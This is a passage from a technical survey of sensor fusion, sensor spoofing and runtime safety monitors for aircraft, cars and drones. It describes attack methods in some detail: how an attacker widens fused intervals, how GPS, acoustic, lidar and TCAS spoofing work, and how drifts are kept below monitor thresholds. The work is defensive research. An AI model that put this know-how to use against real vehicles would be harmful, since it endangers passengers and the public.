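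The algorithm is meant for networks in which several units each have a sensor, exchange readings and calculate their own estimates. A faulty unit may send different readings to different recipients, so even the working units can reach different estimates. Ao and colleagues proved a limit on this disagreement. With five units, one of them faulty, their limit is about 31% lower than the limit for Marzullo's algorithm. The advantage shrinks in larger networks, to about 4% with 30 units, ten of them faulty.

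### An attacker who knows the algorithm

A random fault is unlikely to produce the most harmful reading, but an attacker can search for it. Ivanov and colleagues considered an attacker who controls fewer than half of the sensors, knows the algorithm and wants to avoid detection. The system discards any interval that does not overlap the result, so the attacker must send intervals that do. If the attacker controls no more than f sensors, the result still contains the true value, and a system that checks the whole interval will not miss a real danger. But the attacker can widen the result until the system reports a danger that does not exist.

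Ivanov and colleagues proved that an attacker who controls the least precise sensors cannot make the worst case worse than it is without an attack. An attacker who controls the most precise sensors can do as much damage as one who controls any other group of the same size. Designers should therefore protect the most precise sensors first.

The order in which sensors send their readings also matters. In many vehicles, the sensors share a data line and can read each other's messages, so an attacker who controls the last sensor to send can see all the other readings first. Ivanov and colleagues recommend that the most precise sensors send first. The reverse order was better in some individual cases, but in every system they calculated, the recommended order was at least as good on average. For five sensors with intervals 5, 5, 5, 5 and 20 units wide, two of them under attack, the fused interval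 averaged 6.7 units wide in the recommended order and 10.3 in the reverse order.

Earlier readings can narrow the result further. If a vehicle's speed can change by at most a known amount between readings, the software can widen a sensor's previous interval by that amount and keep only the part that overlaps the sensor's new interval. This never widens the result, but it treats a sensor as faulty if it has been wrong even once. For sensors with temporary faults, Ivanov and colleagues give a less precise method that combines the fused results of successive rounds. Park, Ivanov and colleagues developed a version for sensors whose temporary faults follow known patterns. It detects some attacks from inconsistencies between pairs of sensors.

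Ivanov and colleagues tested their recommendations in a simulation of three LandShark military robots driving in a line at 10 mph. Each robot had two wheel encoders, whose intervals were 0.2 mph wide, a GPS receiver (1 mph) and a camera (2 mph). The attacker controlled one randomly chosen sensor, and the robot raised an alarm if the result reached 10.5 mph or 9.5 mph. All these alarms were false:

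| Sending order | Alarms for high / low speed, current readings only | Alarms for high / low speed, with earlier readings |
|---|---|---|
| Most precise first | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Random | 5.2% / 5.6% | 4.9% / 4.8% |
| Least precise first | 15.3% / 16.8% | 3.0% / 2.6% |

The zeros follow from the algorithm. With f set to 1, each end of the result must lie in three of the four intervals, and so in at least one encoder's interval. If both encoders are working, the result stays within 0.2 mph of the true speed. The attacker can therefore cause an alarm only by compromising an encoder. If the compromised encoder sends last, the attacker can see where the GPS and camera intervals overlap and place the false interval at the edge of that overlap. If the encoders send first, the attacker does not yet know those intervals and must keep the false interval close to the encoder's correct reading to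 be sure of avoiding detection.

In tests on a real LandShark robot with a GPS receiver and two encoders, the researchers attacked one encoder. The fused speed interval averaged 0.399 m/s wide when the most precise sensors sent their readings first and 0.652 m/s wide in the reverse order. These experiments show how much an attacker who controls one sensor can widen the interval. In the simulated robots, an attacker who controlled both encoders could have made the interval miss the true speed.

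### Sensors that measure different things

The algorithms so far need several measurements of the same quantity. Many machines have sensors for different quantities that are related by physics, such as position and speed. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how many corrupted sensors such a machine can tolerate. They considered linear systems:

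next state = A × state

readings = C × state + errors

A and C are known matrices, so each new value and each reading is a weighted sum of the current state's values. Known commands can be added to the first equation without changing the results. The errors are zero for working sensors and can be any numbers for corrupted ones. Fawzi and colleagues assume nothing about the attacker except that it corrupts at most s sensors, and the same ones throughout.

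A system is observable from a set of sensors if their readings over time are enough to determine its state. When up to s sensors are corrupted and the others are free of noise, software can recover the true state exactly if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) uses this form of the condition, which is equivalent to one that Fawzi and colleagues proved earlier.

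Consider a car that moves at constant speed along a straight road and has two position sensors and ten speedometers. One position sensor is enough to determine the state, because two successive positions also give the speed. Speedometers alone cannot show where the car is. If one position sensor always reads 100 m more than the other, both are consistent with all ten speedometers, so there is no way to tell which is right, even though only one of the 12 sensors is corrupted. The condition fails for s = 1 because removing both position sensors makes the position unobservable. Another speedometer would not help, but a third position sensor would.

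The number is 2s because two different states can explain the same readings, each with up to s corrupted sensors. Suppose two states would produce the same readings on all but 2s sensors, and half of those 2s sensors give the readings for one state while the other half give the readings for the other. Exactly s sensors are corrupted whichever state is true, and the readings are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell the states apart.

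Conversely, suppose the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed, and two states could both explain the readings. In each explanation, at most s sensors are corrupted, so at least n − 2s sensors are correct in both. These sensors are enough to determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

Recovery is therefore impossible if half or more of the sensors may be corrupted, because removing 2s sensors would leave none. Detecting corruption is easier, because the system only has to stay observable after the removal of any s sensors. The Boeing 737 MAX's two vanes meet this weaker condition for one fault. The revised MCAS can therefore detect a disagreement and switch itself off, but it cannot tell from the vanes alone which one is right.

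Checking the 2s condition directly means testing every possible set of 2s sensors. There are 38,760 sets for 20 sensors with three corrupted, and about 10 billion for 50 sensors with five corrupted. Engineers do this check only once, but the machine has to recover the state repeatedly during operation. Trying every possible set of corrupted sensors would take up to 1,140 attempts each time for the smaller system and 2.1 million for the larger one.

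Fawzi and colleagues proposed a faster algorithm based on compressed sensing, a technique for reconstructing signals from few measurements. Such methods usually minimise the total size of the errors instead of the number of corrupted sensors, which is much quicker but guarantees the right answer only under stricter conditions. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) uses a solver that splits the problem into cases, as Reluplex does for neural networks. The paper also extends the observability condition to nonlinear systems.

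Real sensors are also noisy, and an attacker can hide small errors in the noise, so exact recovery is no longer possible. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) describes a method for detecting attacks in noisy systems. The method's guarantees depend on the same kind of observability.

In *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, Tian, Li and Zhong (2026) add small disturbances to a machine's commands to expose corrupted sensors. Their method relies on knowing which sensors are secure. They use those sensors to calculate which readings are possible without an attack and which are possible under each suspected attack. The disturbances push these two sets of readings apart. Once the sets no longer overlap, the attack will be detected, even if it affects several sensors at once. They tested the method in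 simulations of a drone with false satellite-navigation and lidar data.

The same idea could expose a frozen vane, because its reading would not change when the nose moved. But the aircraft would have to make small, otherwise unnecessary movements, and its designers would have to know which other sensors they could trust.

### Two frozen vanes

Suppose an aircraft has three angle-of-attack vanes, each accurate to within half a degree when working, and the true angle is 8 degrees. Two vanes have frozen at 4 degrees and report [3.5, 4.5]. The third works and reports [7.5, 8.5]. With f set to 1, Marzullo's algorithm finds the points that lie in at least two intervals and returns [3.5, 4.5]. This interval is only one degree wide, but its upper end is 3.5 degrees below the true angle.

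The rule for detecting faulty sensors then makes the software discard the good vane, because its interval does not overlap the result. The computers on Lufthansa 1829 did much the same. If the faulty vanes had frozen at slightly different angles, such as 4 and 4.4 degrees, the result would be [3.9, 4.5], which would look more precise than any single vane's interval but still be wrong.

Rushby's proof remains valid, but his axiom about the number of faulty sensors is false here. Setting f to 2 would make the axiom true and give [3.5, 8.5], which contains the true angle, but 2 is more than half of the three sensors, so the interval's width would have no limit. This interval would not determine whether stall protection that acts above 7 degrees should activate.

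Secure state estimation has the same problem. Any one vane is enough to measure the angle, so three vanes meet the 2s condition for tolerating one corrupted sensor, but the condition cannot be used to predict how many vanes will freeze.

### When a limit on the number of faults helps

These theorems replace trust in each sensor with trust in a limit on the number of faulty ones. This would have helped on Qantas Flight 72. Assuming an error bound of half a degree for each unit's angle of attack, the intervals during a spike would have been about [50.1, 51.1], [1.8, 2.8] and [1.8, 2.8]. With f set to 1, the result is [1.8, 2.8], regardless of when the spikes occur. Unlike Airbus's filter, this algorithm only needs two of the three units to be right.

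Like the median, it would still have trouble in sideways flight, when errors in vanes 2 and 3 could count as two faults. The designers could widen the intervals to include these errors, so that the vanes would count as working, but the results would be less precise.

A limit on the number of faults is most useful when each additional fault needs a separate cause or, in an attack, a separate effort. Marzullo's method requires sensors that "fail independently". In his example, a computer controls a train and gets the train's position from sensors on the track. He added a position estimate calculated from the commands sent to the train. This estimate does not depend on the track sensors and can expose some of their faults.

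An aircraft could use calculated angles of attack in a similar way. Suppose that, with a true angle of 8 degrees, a calculation from pitch and flight path gives [7, 9] and another from the required lift gives [6.5, 9.5]. There are at least two ways to combine these with the three vanes:

| Method | Two vanes frozen at 4 degrees | All three frozen at 4 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the vanes and calculations as five sensors, with f = 2 | [7.5, 8.5], correct | [3.5, 4.5], false |
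| Combine the vanes into one interval, then treat it and the calculations as three sensors, with f = 1 | [7, 9], correct | [7, 9], correct |

Combining the vanes first gives a less precise result, but it tolerates anything that affects only the vanes, because f then counts groups of sensors that could fail together. It would still fail if both calculations used data from the same faulty inertial unit. Engineers have to find such shared dependencies through the common mode analysis that certification already calls for, and choose the groups and f accordingly.

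## Spoofed sensors and the limits of a verified controller

An attacker who wants a machine to act on false data can tamper with the data inside its computers or deceive a sensor from outside. Formal verification works very well against tampering. The best evidence comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. At the start, a team of expert attackers could take over the programme's test vehicles remotely. At the end, the same team attacked Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, while two test pilots were on board. DARPA (2025) reports that the attack failed and that the pilots noticed no difference from the ordinary version.

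The protected vehicles used seL4, an operating-system kernel whose code its developers have proved correct. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the memory and which devices. Fisher, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, describes a mission computer on which seL4 kept two partitions apart. One contained the security-critical code, including the code for communicating with the ground station and the flight-control computer. The other ran the camera software on Linux, and the attackers installed their own code there. HACMS researchers proved several properties of the whole system:

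- Programs access memory only in permitted ways.
- Malformed or unauthenticated messages cannot harm the vehicle.
- The vehicle acts on every authenticated message that it receives.

In August 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack a HACMS quadcopter. They failed too, as Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list.

None of these properties concerns whether a position reading is true. A receiver that picks up a false satellite signal calculates a wrong position and passes it on in a correctly formed message. Little Bird's camera could also guide the helicopter by calculating the coordinates of a point on the ground for it to circle, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). Isolation can stop a virus in the camera software from spreading, but it cannot correct wrong coordinates.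 *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out a similar gap in HACMS, which did not consider seemingly harmless commands that make an aircraft fail.

The proofs still make an attack much harder. An attacker who cannot break into the computer over a network has to influence the sensor physically, which usually means being nearby with suitable equipment.

### Attacks on four kinds of sensor

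Civil GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a receiver may accept an imitation. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes a field test in which false signals gave the team partial control of a small unmanned helicopter and caused navigation errors from which it could not recover. In *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017), Bhatti and Humphreys describe steering a 65-metre yacht off course without triggering an alarm, using a transmitter on board and with the owner's consent. Each demonstration used a single vehicle, so neither provides a general success rate.

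Sound can disturb the gyroscopes in drones, which measure rotation with a tiny vibrating structure. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 gyroscope models and found that seven resonated with sound below 30 kHz. They then attacked two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one crashed in all 20 trials. The loudspeaker was on the drone, so an attack from a distance would need a much more powerful speaker.

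Accelerometers have a similar weakness. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested 20 models from five manufacturers. They could use sound to shift the output of 75% of the models and to make 65% produce readings of their choice. In one demonstration, they steered a phone-controlled toy car by playing a music file on the phone that disturbed the phone's own accelerometer.

Many cars measure wheel speed magnetically. In a laboratory, Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Non-invasive Spoofing Attacks for Anti-lock Braking Systems*, placed an electromagnetic device next to industrial wheel-speed sensors and made them output a chosen speed. An attacker would have to fix the device underneath the car. The attack would defeat the braking car's simple monitor, which relied on the wheel speed.

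Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect an obstacle that did not exist. Adding false laser returns usually failed to produce a detection by the software's neural network, but about 75% of attempts succeeded after the researchers optimised the pattern of the returns. They tested the software on recorded and simulated data, not in a moving car.

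### False aircraft on a TCAS display

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on most airliners, seemed harder to deceive because it measures distance itself, by timing replies from other aircraft's transponders. The calculation assumes that every transponder waits the same fixed time before replying. A false transponder that replies sooner appears closer than it is, but earlier attempts had failed because there was so little time to reply.

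Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, carried out the first working attack. They used certified aircraft equipment inside a shielded enclosure and radio hardware costing about $10,000. In 25 runs, they simulated an aircraft approaching at 100 knots, and the display placed it with a median error of about 125 m. In another 200 runs, a nearby false aircraft always triggered, within 20 seconds, a resolution advisory (an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed).

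With this hardware, the attacker could make a false aircraft appear right next to the target from up to 4.2 km away. An airliner at cruising speed covers that distance in about 16 seconds, and Longo and colleagues used this time to estimate an 80% chance of triggering an advisory. The estimate combines a laboratory result with a calculation, and it fits cruising aircraft poorly because they usually fly about 10 km up, out of range of a transmitter on the ground. Aircraft near an airport are lower and slower, which gives an attacker more time, but TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 ft.

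A real attack would also be harder than the laboratory one. The attacker would need a powerful transmitter and the target's precise position, and would have to separate the target's signals from those of other aircraft.

A second attack disables resolution advisories by imitating a ground station. In the laboratory, it worked immediately every time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory on both weaknesses on 21 January 2025. CISA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* rates their severity on two versions of a ten-point scale:

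| Weakness | Severity, older / newer scale | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| False aircraft can trigger advisories | 6.1 / 6.0 | None available |
| False ground station can disable advisories | 8.2 / 7.1 | Upgrade to ACAS X or to a transponder that meets a newer standard |

CISA considered attacks outside a laboratory unlikely and knew of none. The manufacturers that Longo and colleagues contacted acknowledged the problem but saw no need to act, because it affects any device that follows the standard. A proof that TCAS software conforms to the standard would therefore not help. Upgrading to ACAS X would not remove the first weakness either. Longo and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which attacks on ACAS X succeeded in 44% to 79% of cases and changed the aircraft's altitude by 590 ft on average.

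### The alerts near Washington in March 2025

On 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after CISA's advisory, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about an aircraft that nobody could see. An airliner and an Army helicopter had collided there a month earlier, killing 67 people. According to a letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), the false alerts led to ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings.

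The letter says that the FAA analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the system for certain frequencies and with filters to protect neighbouring ones, but found that the Secret Service had not met these conditions. At a hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Navy and the Secret Service had tested counter-drone equipment in the frequency band used by TCAS, despite an FAA warning. The FAA's acting head confirmed this, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. FLYING reported that the Secret Service denied testing any such system in the area that day.

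*Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the three hours of alerts from recorded radio calls and 110 messages that eight aircraft broadcast automatically during their advisories. All 110 messages described an intruder with an older type of transponder, and 106 gave its altitude as 2,300 ft. The intruder's median reported distance was 370 m, yet no pilot saw it and it did not appear on the controllers' radar.

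The distances also rule out a stationary object, because circles drawn around the aircraft at the reported distances do not meet at a single point. A real aircraft keeping pace with one airliner after another would have been visible in that weather. Longo and colleagues therefore conclude that a transmitter on the ground was imitating an aircraft and making it appear closer than the transmitter was. In a shielded test, they made a false aircraft appear 1.9 km closer in this way.

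This explanation is compatible with the FAA's, which identified a source but not how it produced such consistent readings. Accidental noise would be unlikely to produce them. Longo and colleagues suggest that a counter-drone system might deliberately create false traffic to keep aircraft away, but they have no direct evidence that this one did. They also call the events evidence of a cyberattack, which is too strong if a government system caused them by mistake. The data can show what kind of signal was involved, but not the intent behind it. Whatever the intent, the events show that false aircraft can trigger advisories outside a laboratory.

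The reported instructions were to descend, because the intruder seemed to be above the aircraft. Two pilots recalled being at roughly 1,200 ft at the time. TCAS standards require pilots to follow such an instruction even if an air traffic controller says otherwise, so a false instruction to descend can be dangerous close to the ground.

### Satellite-navigation interference in 2025 and 2026

Interference with satellite navigation is much more common than false TCAS traffic. Jamming drowns out the real signal, so the receiver usually loses its position and can report the failure. A spoofed receiver may instead keep reporting a wrong position, which the aircraft can then broadcast to others over ADS-B.

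Airlines reported 67% more jamming and 193% more spoofing in 2025 than in 2023, according to their trade association, IATA (2026). Part of the increase could come from more diligent reporting. A separate risk assessment (IATA, 2026) uses flight data collected by IATA, which avoid that problem. It gives 28.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. This measure can miss spoofing, however, because a spoofed receiver does not necessarily lose the signal.

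Interference also occurs outside war zones. India recorded 1,951 cases between November 2023 and November 2025, according to GPS World. On 9 November 2026, suspected GPS jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

Authorities often learn of interference only from pilots. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the FAA cannot detect spoofing or jamming in real time, which FAA officials blamed on their budget. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026, makes nine recommendations, starting with a full assessment of the threats. According to the report, spoofing caused a 2022 disruption around Dallas that delayed more than 230 departures.

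### Attacks that no monitor can detect

Better software can detect many false signals, but Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2013), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an exact condition under which detection is impossible. Their monitor knows the machine's equations and commands, sees every reading and has unlimited computing power. An attack is undetectable if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, for which

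readings(x₁, attack, t) = readings(x₂, no attack, t) at every time t.

Any monitor that raises an alarm in the first case must also raise one in the second, where nothing is wrong.

In a linear system, we can subtract one history from the other, so an undetectable attack exists exactly when some attack, starting from a nonzero state, keeps all the readings at zero. Engineers can check this from the system's matrices without simulating any attacks.

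Suppose a drone flies in a straight line at a steady 10 m/s. It has a satellite receiver and a perfect accelerometer, and its software does not know the initial speed. From the start, an attacker makes the position advance at 12 m/s:

| Time | True position | Position reading | Accelerometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m/s² |
| 10 s | 100 m | 120 m | 0 m/s² |
| 60 s | 600 m | 720 m | 0 m/s² |

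A drone that really flew at 12 m/s would produce the same readings, so no monitor can detect the attack. Subtracting that drone's motion from the attacked drone's gives an initial speed of −2 m/s. The position reading stays at zero because the attack adds an offset that grows by 2 m every second.

If the attack starts later, the reported speed suddenly rises from 10 to 12 m/s while the accelerometer shows no acceleration. No legitimate flight produces this combination, so a monitor can raise an alarm. The accelerometer would also help if the software had a record that the drone started from rest.

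Real accelerometers have errors, which an attacker can exploit. If the specification permits an error of 0.01 m/s², a false position can accelerate away from the true one at that rate and still match a legitimate flight. After t seconds the difference is ½ × 0.01 × t² metres, which is 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. If a controller were proved safe for position errors of up to 5 m, the error would exceed that limit after about 32 seconds, although every reading would still be plausible.

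The condition shows whether an undetectable attack exists, but not whether anyone could carry it out. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole system and its state. A real attacker has to estimate the drone's movements and may make a mistake that reveals the attack.

### What the defences trust

Authentication can prove where a message came from, but not that it arrived on time or that its contents are true. Galileo, the European satellite-navigation system, adds authentication codes to its navigation data. But a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, so an attacker who records genuine signals and retransmits them late can still cause it to calculate a false position. The receiver therefore needs a reliable clock or another way to detect the delay. An aircraft with a spoofed GPS receiver could sign its ADS-B messages correctly and still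 broadcast the wrong position.

Adding authentication to TCAS would require changes on aircraft worldwide. During the transition, TCAS would still have to accept replies from older transponders, so an attacker could imitate one. The false aircraft near Washington appeared to have an older transponder.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal, so a radio transmitter cannot feed them a false position. But they need a correct starting point, and their errors grow with time. If the software regularly corrects them with satellite positions, a spoofing error that grows slowly can also enter the inertial estimate, and comparing the two may no longer reveal it. Sound can also disturb the inertial sensors in small drones.

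Checks based on a different physical quantity can limit what an attacker can imitate. Longo and colleagues favour two for TCAS, which airlines could install on one aircraft at a time. One measures the vertical angle from which a reply arrives, and the other uses the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency caused by motion, to estimate how fast the other aircraft is approaching. With the first check, an attacker who wanted to trigger a descent would need an antenna above the target. If the signals near Washington came from the ground, this check should have exposed them, because the supposed intruder was above the airliners. However, the vertical angle may be difficult to measure accurately enough. TCAS specifications allow errors of up to 27 degrees in the horizontal bearing, more than five times the error that could lead the ACAS Xu networks into a collision.

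*Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, an IATA presentation by Careen, recommends keeping ground-based radio navigation beacons until there are robust alternatives. False satellite signals do not affect these beacons, so they can reveal a slow drift that the inertial sensors would miss. An attacker could also imitate a beacon, because beacon signals are not authenticated either. But that would take a separate transmitter and a false signal that matched the false satellite signal, whereas a single transmitter can imitate all the satellites a receiver uses.

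## Monitors that check a proof's assumptions in operation

A runtime monitor continuously makes comparisons like the one between ground beacons and satellite positions, and triggers a fallback if the readings no longer fit the model behind a safety proof. Such checks are needed because a proof covers a real machine only as far as the model describes it adequately, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out.

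The simplest monitor, which would check the safety property itself, would detect a violation too late. For example, a check that the gap between a car and a parked lorry is greater than zero would fail only once the car had hit the lorry. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) note in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that a car cannot undo such an error, although a program can often stop and recover from one. Their method, ModelPlex, uses the safety proof to derive a condition that fails earlier.

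### Deriving a monitor from a proof

ModelPlex starts from a safety theorem in differential dynamic logic and derives a condition from the theorem's model. The condition relates the values before and after one round of control and motion, and it holds only if the model allows that step. If the machine starts in a safe state and every step meets the condition, the theorem covers the actual run. The theorem prover KeYmaera X does the slow work in advance, such as removing the differential equations, so the computer only has to evaluate a formula in operation.

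For the braking car with exact sensing, the condition has two parts:

- **Command:** brake, or the gap is more than 42 m.
- **Motion before braking:** new gap = old gap − 2 m.

Because the monitor can check the command before it takes effect, the controller can be anything, even an unverified neural network. If the controller tries to keep driving at 41 m, the monitor replaces its command with full braking, which the proof has shown to be safe. An older design called Simplex also switches from a complex controller to a simple, trusted one, but ModelPlex derives the switching condition from the proof and also checks the motion.

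Deviations in the motion are harder to correct because the monitor detects them only after they happen. If the brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5, the next readings can reveal it, but the car may already be too close to stop. Mitsch and Platzer's theorem for this case guarantees safety only if the fallback acts from the start of the deviation. ModelPlex can also check in advance whether a command would remain safe if the motion deviated from the model by up to a stated amount, which in effect adds a margin.

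### Readings with bounded error

With a real sensor, the equation for the motion would fail almost every time, because the readings are slightly off. The 2018 extension therefore checks whether any true state within the error bounds could explain the readings. If the car's sensor is accurate to within 3 m, the condition for two successive readings is:

some true gap g lies within 3 m of the old reading, and g − 2 lies within 3 m of the new one.

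The check allows the change between two readings to be wrong by up to 6 m. It catches a jump from 60 to 100 m at once, but a frozen reading passes every time because each cycle adds a discrepancy of only 2 m.

Mitsch and Platzer solve this problem with a second version that carries the range of possible true values from one cycle to the next. Suppose the reading freezes at 100 m:

| Time | Possible gaps predicted from the previous cycle | Possible gaps that also fit the reading |
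|---|---|---|
| 0 s | | 97 to 103 m |
| 0.1 s | 95 to 101 m | 97 to 101 m |
| 0.2 s | 95 to 99 m | 97 to 99 m |
| 0.3 s | 95 to 97 m | 97 m |
| 0.4 s | 95 m | none |

After four cycles, the readings no longer fit any possible true gap, so the monitor triggers the brakes. With a braking threshold of 45 m, the car could by then be as close as 34 m to the lorry and would hit it at up to 7.7 m/s. Raising the threshold to 51 m leaves enough room to stop even if the sensor freezes at the worst moment.

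The alarm does not identify the cause. A lorry driving away at 20 m/s would produce the same constant reading.

Now suppose every reading is 10 m too high. The readings still fall by 2 m per cycle, so they pass every check on the change between readings. With the 45 m threshold, the car starts braking 33 to 35 m from the lorry and hits it at 7 to 8.4 m/s. Like the attack on the drone, this error is undetectable, because a car 10 m farther from the lorry would produce identical readings.

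This does not contradict Mitsch and Platzer's theorems, which assume "non-faulty sensors" whose errors stay within the stated bound. Mitsch and Platzer leave faults to sensor fusion. Exposing a frozen reading is therefore a useful side effect of the monitor, and its safety guarantee still depends on the trusted-sensor assumption.

A second gap sensor, also accurate to within 3 m, would expose the offset. The two readings would differ by at least 7 m, which is more than the 6 m maximum for two working sensors. The monitor could not identify the faulty sensor, but the car could brake on the smaller reading.

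A frozen sensor is also harder to detect when the true value barely changes. The vanes on XL Airways 888T froze in level cruise, where a constant angle of attack is normal. A monitor could have detected the fault only later, as the aircraft slowed down, and only if it had a model of how the angle should rise as speed falls.

Monitors can make mistakes even in simple systems. In Mitsch and Platzer's simulations with random sensor error, the monitor for a water tank accepted 93% of the steps that fitted the model, but 6% of the steps it accepted did not fit. A monitor for train control did better, accepting 98% of the steps that fitted the model and none that did not.

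### From the model to machine code

The monitor is itself a program and could contain bugs. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, address this with a chain of proofs from the model to the machine code:

1. KeYmaera X proves the model safe, and ModelPlex derives the monitors. Together with a proven fallback, they form a "sandbox" around an untrusted controller.
2. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sandbox represents each number by an interval that contains it. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown. If the check on a command comes out unknown, the sandbox uses the fallback.
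3. A compiler that its developers have proved correct translates the sandbox into machine code.

They demonstrated the method on a small robot that must not hit a wall. The robot may drive only if it cannot reach the wall before its next decision, and otherwise it stops.

The sandbox gets its readings from a function that the user has to write, and the proof assumes that this function returns the true state of the world. In terms of the four-variable model, VeriPhy carries the proof about SOF, the software, down to machine code but assumes that IN, the sensors, is exact.

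The robot's check on the motion would also miss a frozen reading. It requires only that the measured distance be at least as far as the robot will travel before its next decision. It does not require the distance to shrink by the expected amount, because real sensors would often fail such an exact test. Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, decides every 0.1 s, and its distance sensor sticks at 5 m. The check never requires more than 0.05 m, so it succeeds in every cycle until the robot hits the wall.

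If the check fails, the sandbox stops and hands control to the user's recovery code. Bohrer and colleagues do not verify that code, because no fallback is guaranteed to work when all the physical assumptions are false.

### A simulator that did not fit the model

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied these tools to a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway. They first proved that a car following certain rules never collides with another car in the same lane, however long the trip. When they compared the written specification with the simulator, they found several mismatches:

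- The "brake" command only lowered a target speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and accelerate.
- The simulated car always had full braking power, although the specification allowed for less.
- The simulator calculated motion in coarse steps. This produced some crashes even when the car braked as the proof required, and those crashes disappeared with finer steps.

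They trained a new network whose brake command actually braked the car. They tested it in 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard and the network's car had only the minimum braking power. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of the runs. It never crashed when paired with a monitor that replaced unsafe commands, or with a shield that chose the safe command the network ranked highest.

These results show how well a monitor can correct a bad controller, but they do not cover sensor errors, because the controller in the model reads the true positions and speeds. Prebet and colleagues also had to weaken one of the checks. The shield normally works only while the observed motion fits the model, and the simulator deviated from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most situations. They therefore checked only whether the car could still avoid a crash from its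 current state. A gap reading frozen at 100 m could pass such a check indefinitely.

### Shields that learn

A model can also fail by being too cautious. If a designer knows only that a car's brakes deliver at least 4 m/s², the proof has to allow 50 m for stopping from 20 m/s. If road measurements show at least 4.8 m/s², 42 m is enough.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that can use such measurements without a new proof. The bound is a variable in the original proof, which holds for every correct value. In one example, a train estimates how its actual acceleration depends on the commanded one, and the shield permits more actions as the estimate improves. Each new bound has a small probability of being wrong, and the designer limits the total probability to, for example, one in a million. The learning system must decide how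 to weight measurements before it receives their values, so that it can't pick favourable ones.

The guarantee requires the measurement noise to follow a stated distribution. Suppose each measurement of the braking rate has a random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². For a one-in-a-million risk, a single measurement gives a bound 2.4 m/s² from the measured value, while averaging 100 measurements reduces that distance to 0.24 m/s². If the sensor also overstates the braking rate by a constant 0.3 m/s², the second bound is wrong about nine times in ten. Averaging reduces the random error but not the offset, so with more measurements the shield's bound approaches a value that is 0.3 m/s² too high.

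### A safety filter on a fighter aircraft

Safety filters have also flown on a full-size aircraft. In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested one called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and they published the results in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). The filter continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current state. It calculates how close the aircraft would come to any limit during the turn and combines two commands accordingly:

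command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ rises from almost zero far from every limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at a limit, where the filter has full control. Pilots tried to break the limits over five flights and 14 tests. In one test, the filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 ft, and in others it kept the aircraft out of a forbidden area. The load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response to commands was more complicated than in the model. The model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and sets the angle of attack to zero.

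The filter read the aircraft's state from a Lockheed Martin module that connects such software to the VISTA's flight controls. The published design does not check this data, and the tests included hostile pilot commands but no false readings. If the altitude reading were 1,000 ft too high, the filter would enforce an actual floor of 17,700 ft instead of 18,700 ft. The backup turn would not correct the error, because it uses the same altitude reading, along with roll, pitch and heading.

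### When a safe fallback exists

A monitor protects people only if the fallback is safe without the suspect sensor. Some fallbacks meet this condition much more easily than others:

| System | Fallback | What the fallback relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Robot near a wall | Stop | Working brakes |
| Car approaching a lorry | Brake fully | Working brakes, nobody too close behind |
| Highway car in the 2025 study | Brake if the other car is ahead, accelerate if it is behind | Knowing which car is ahead |
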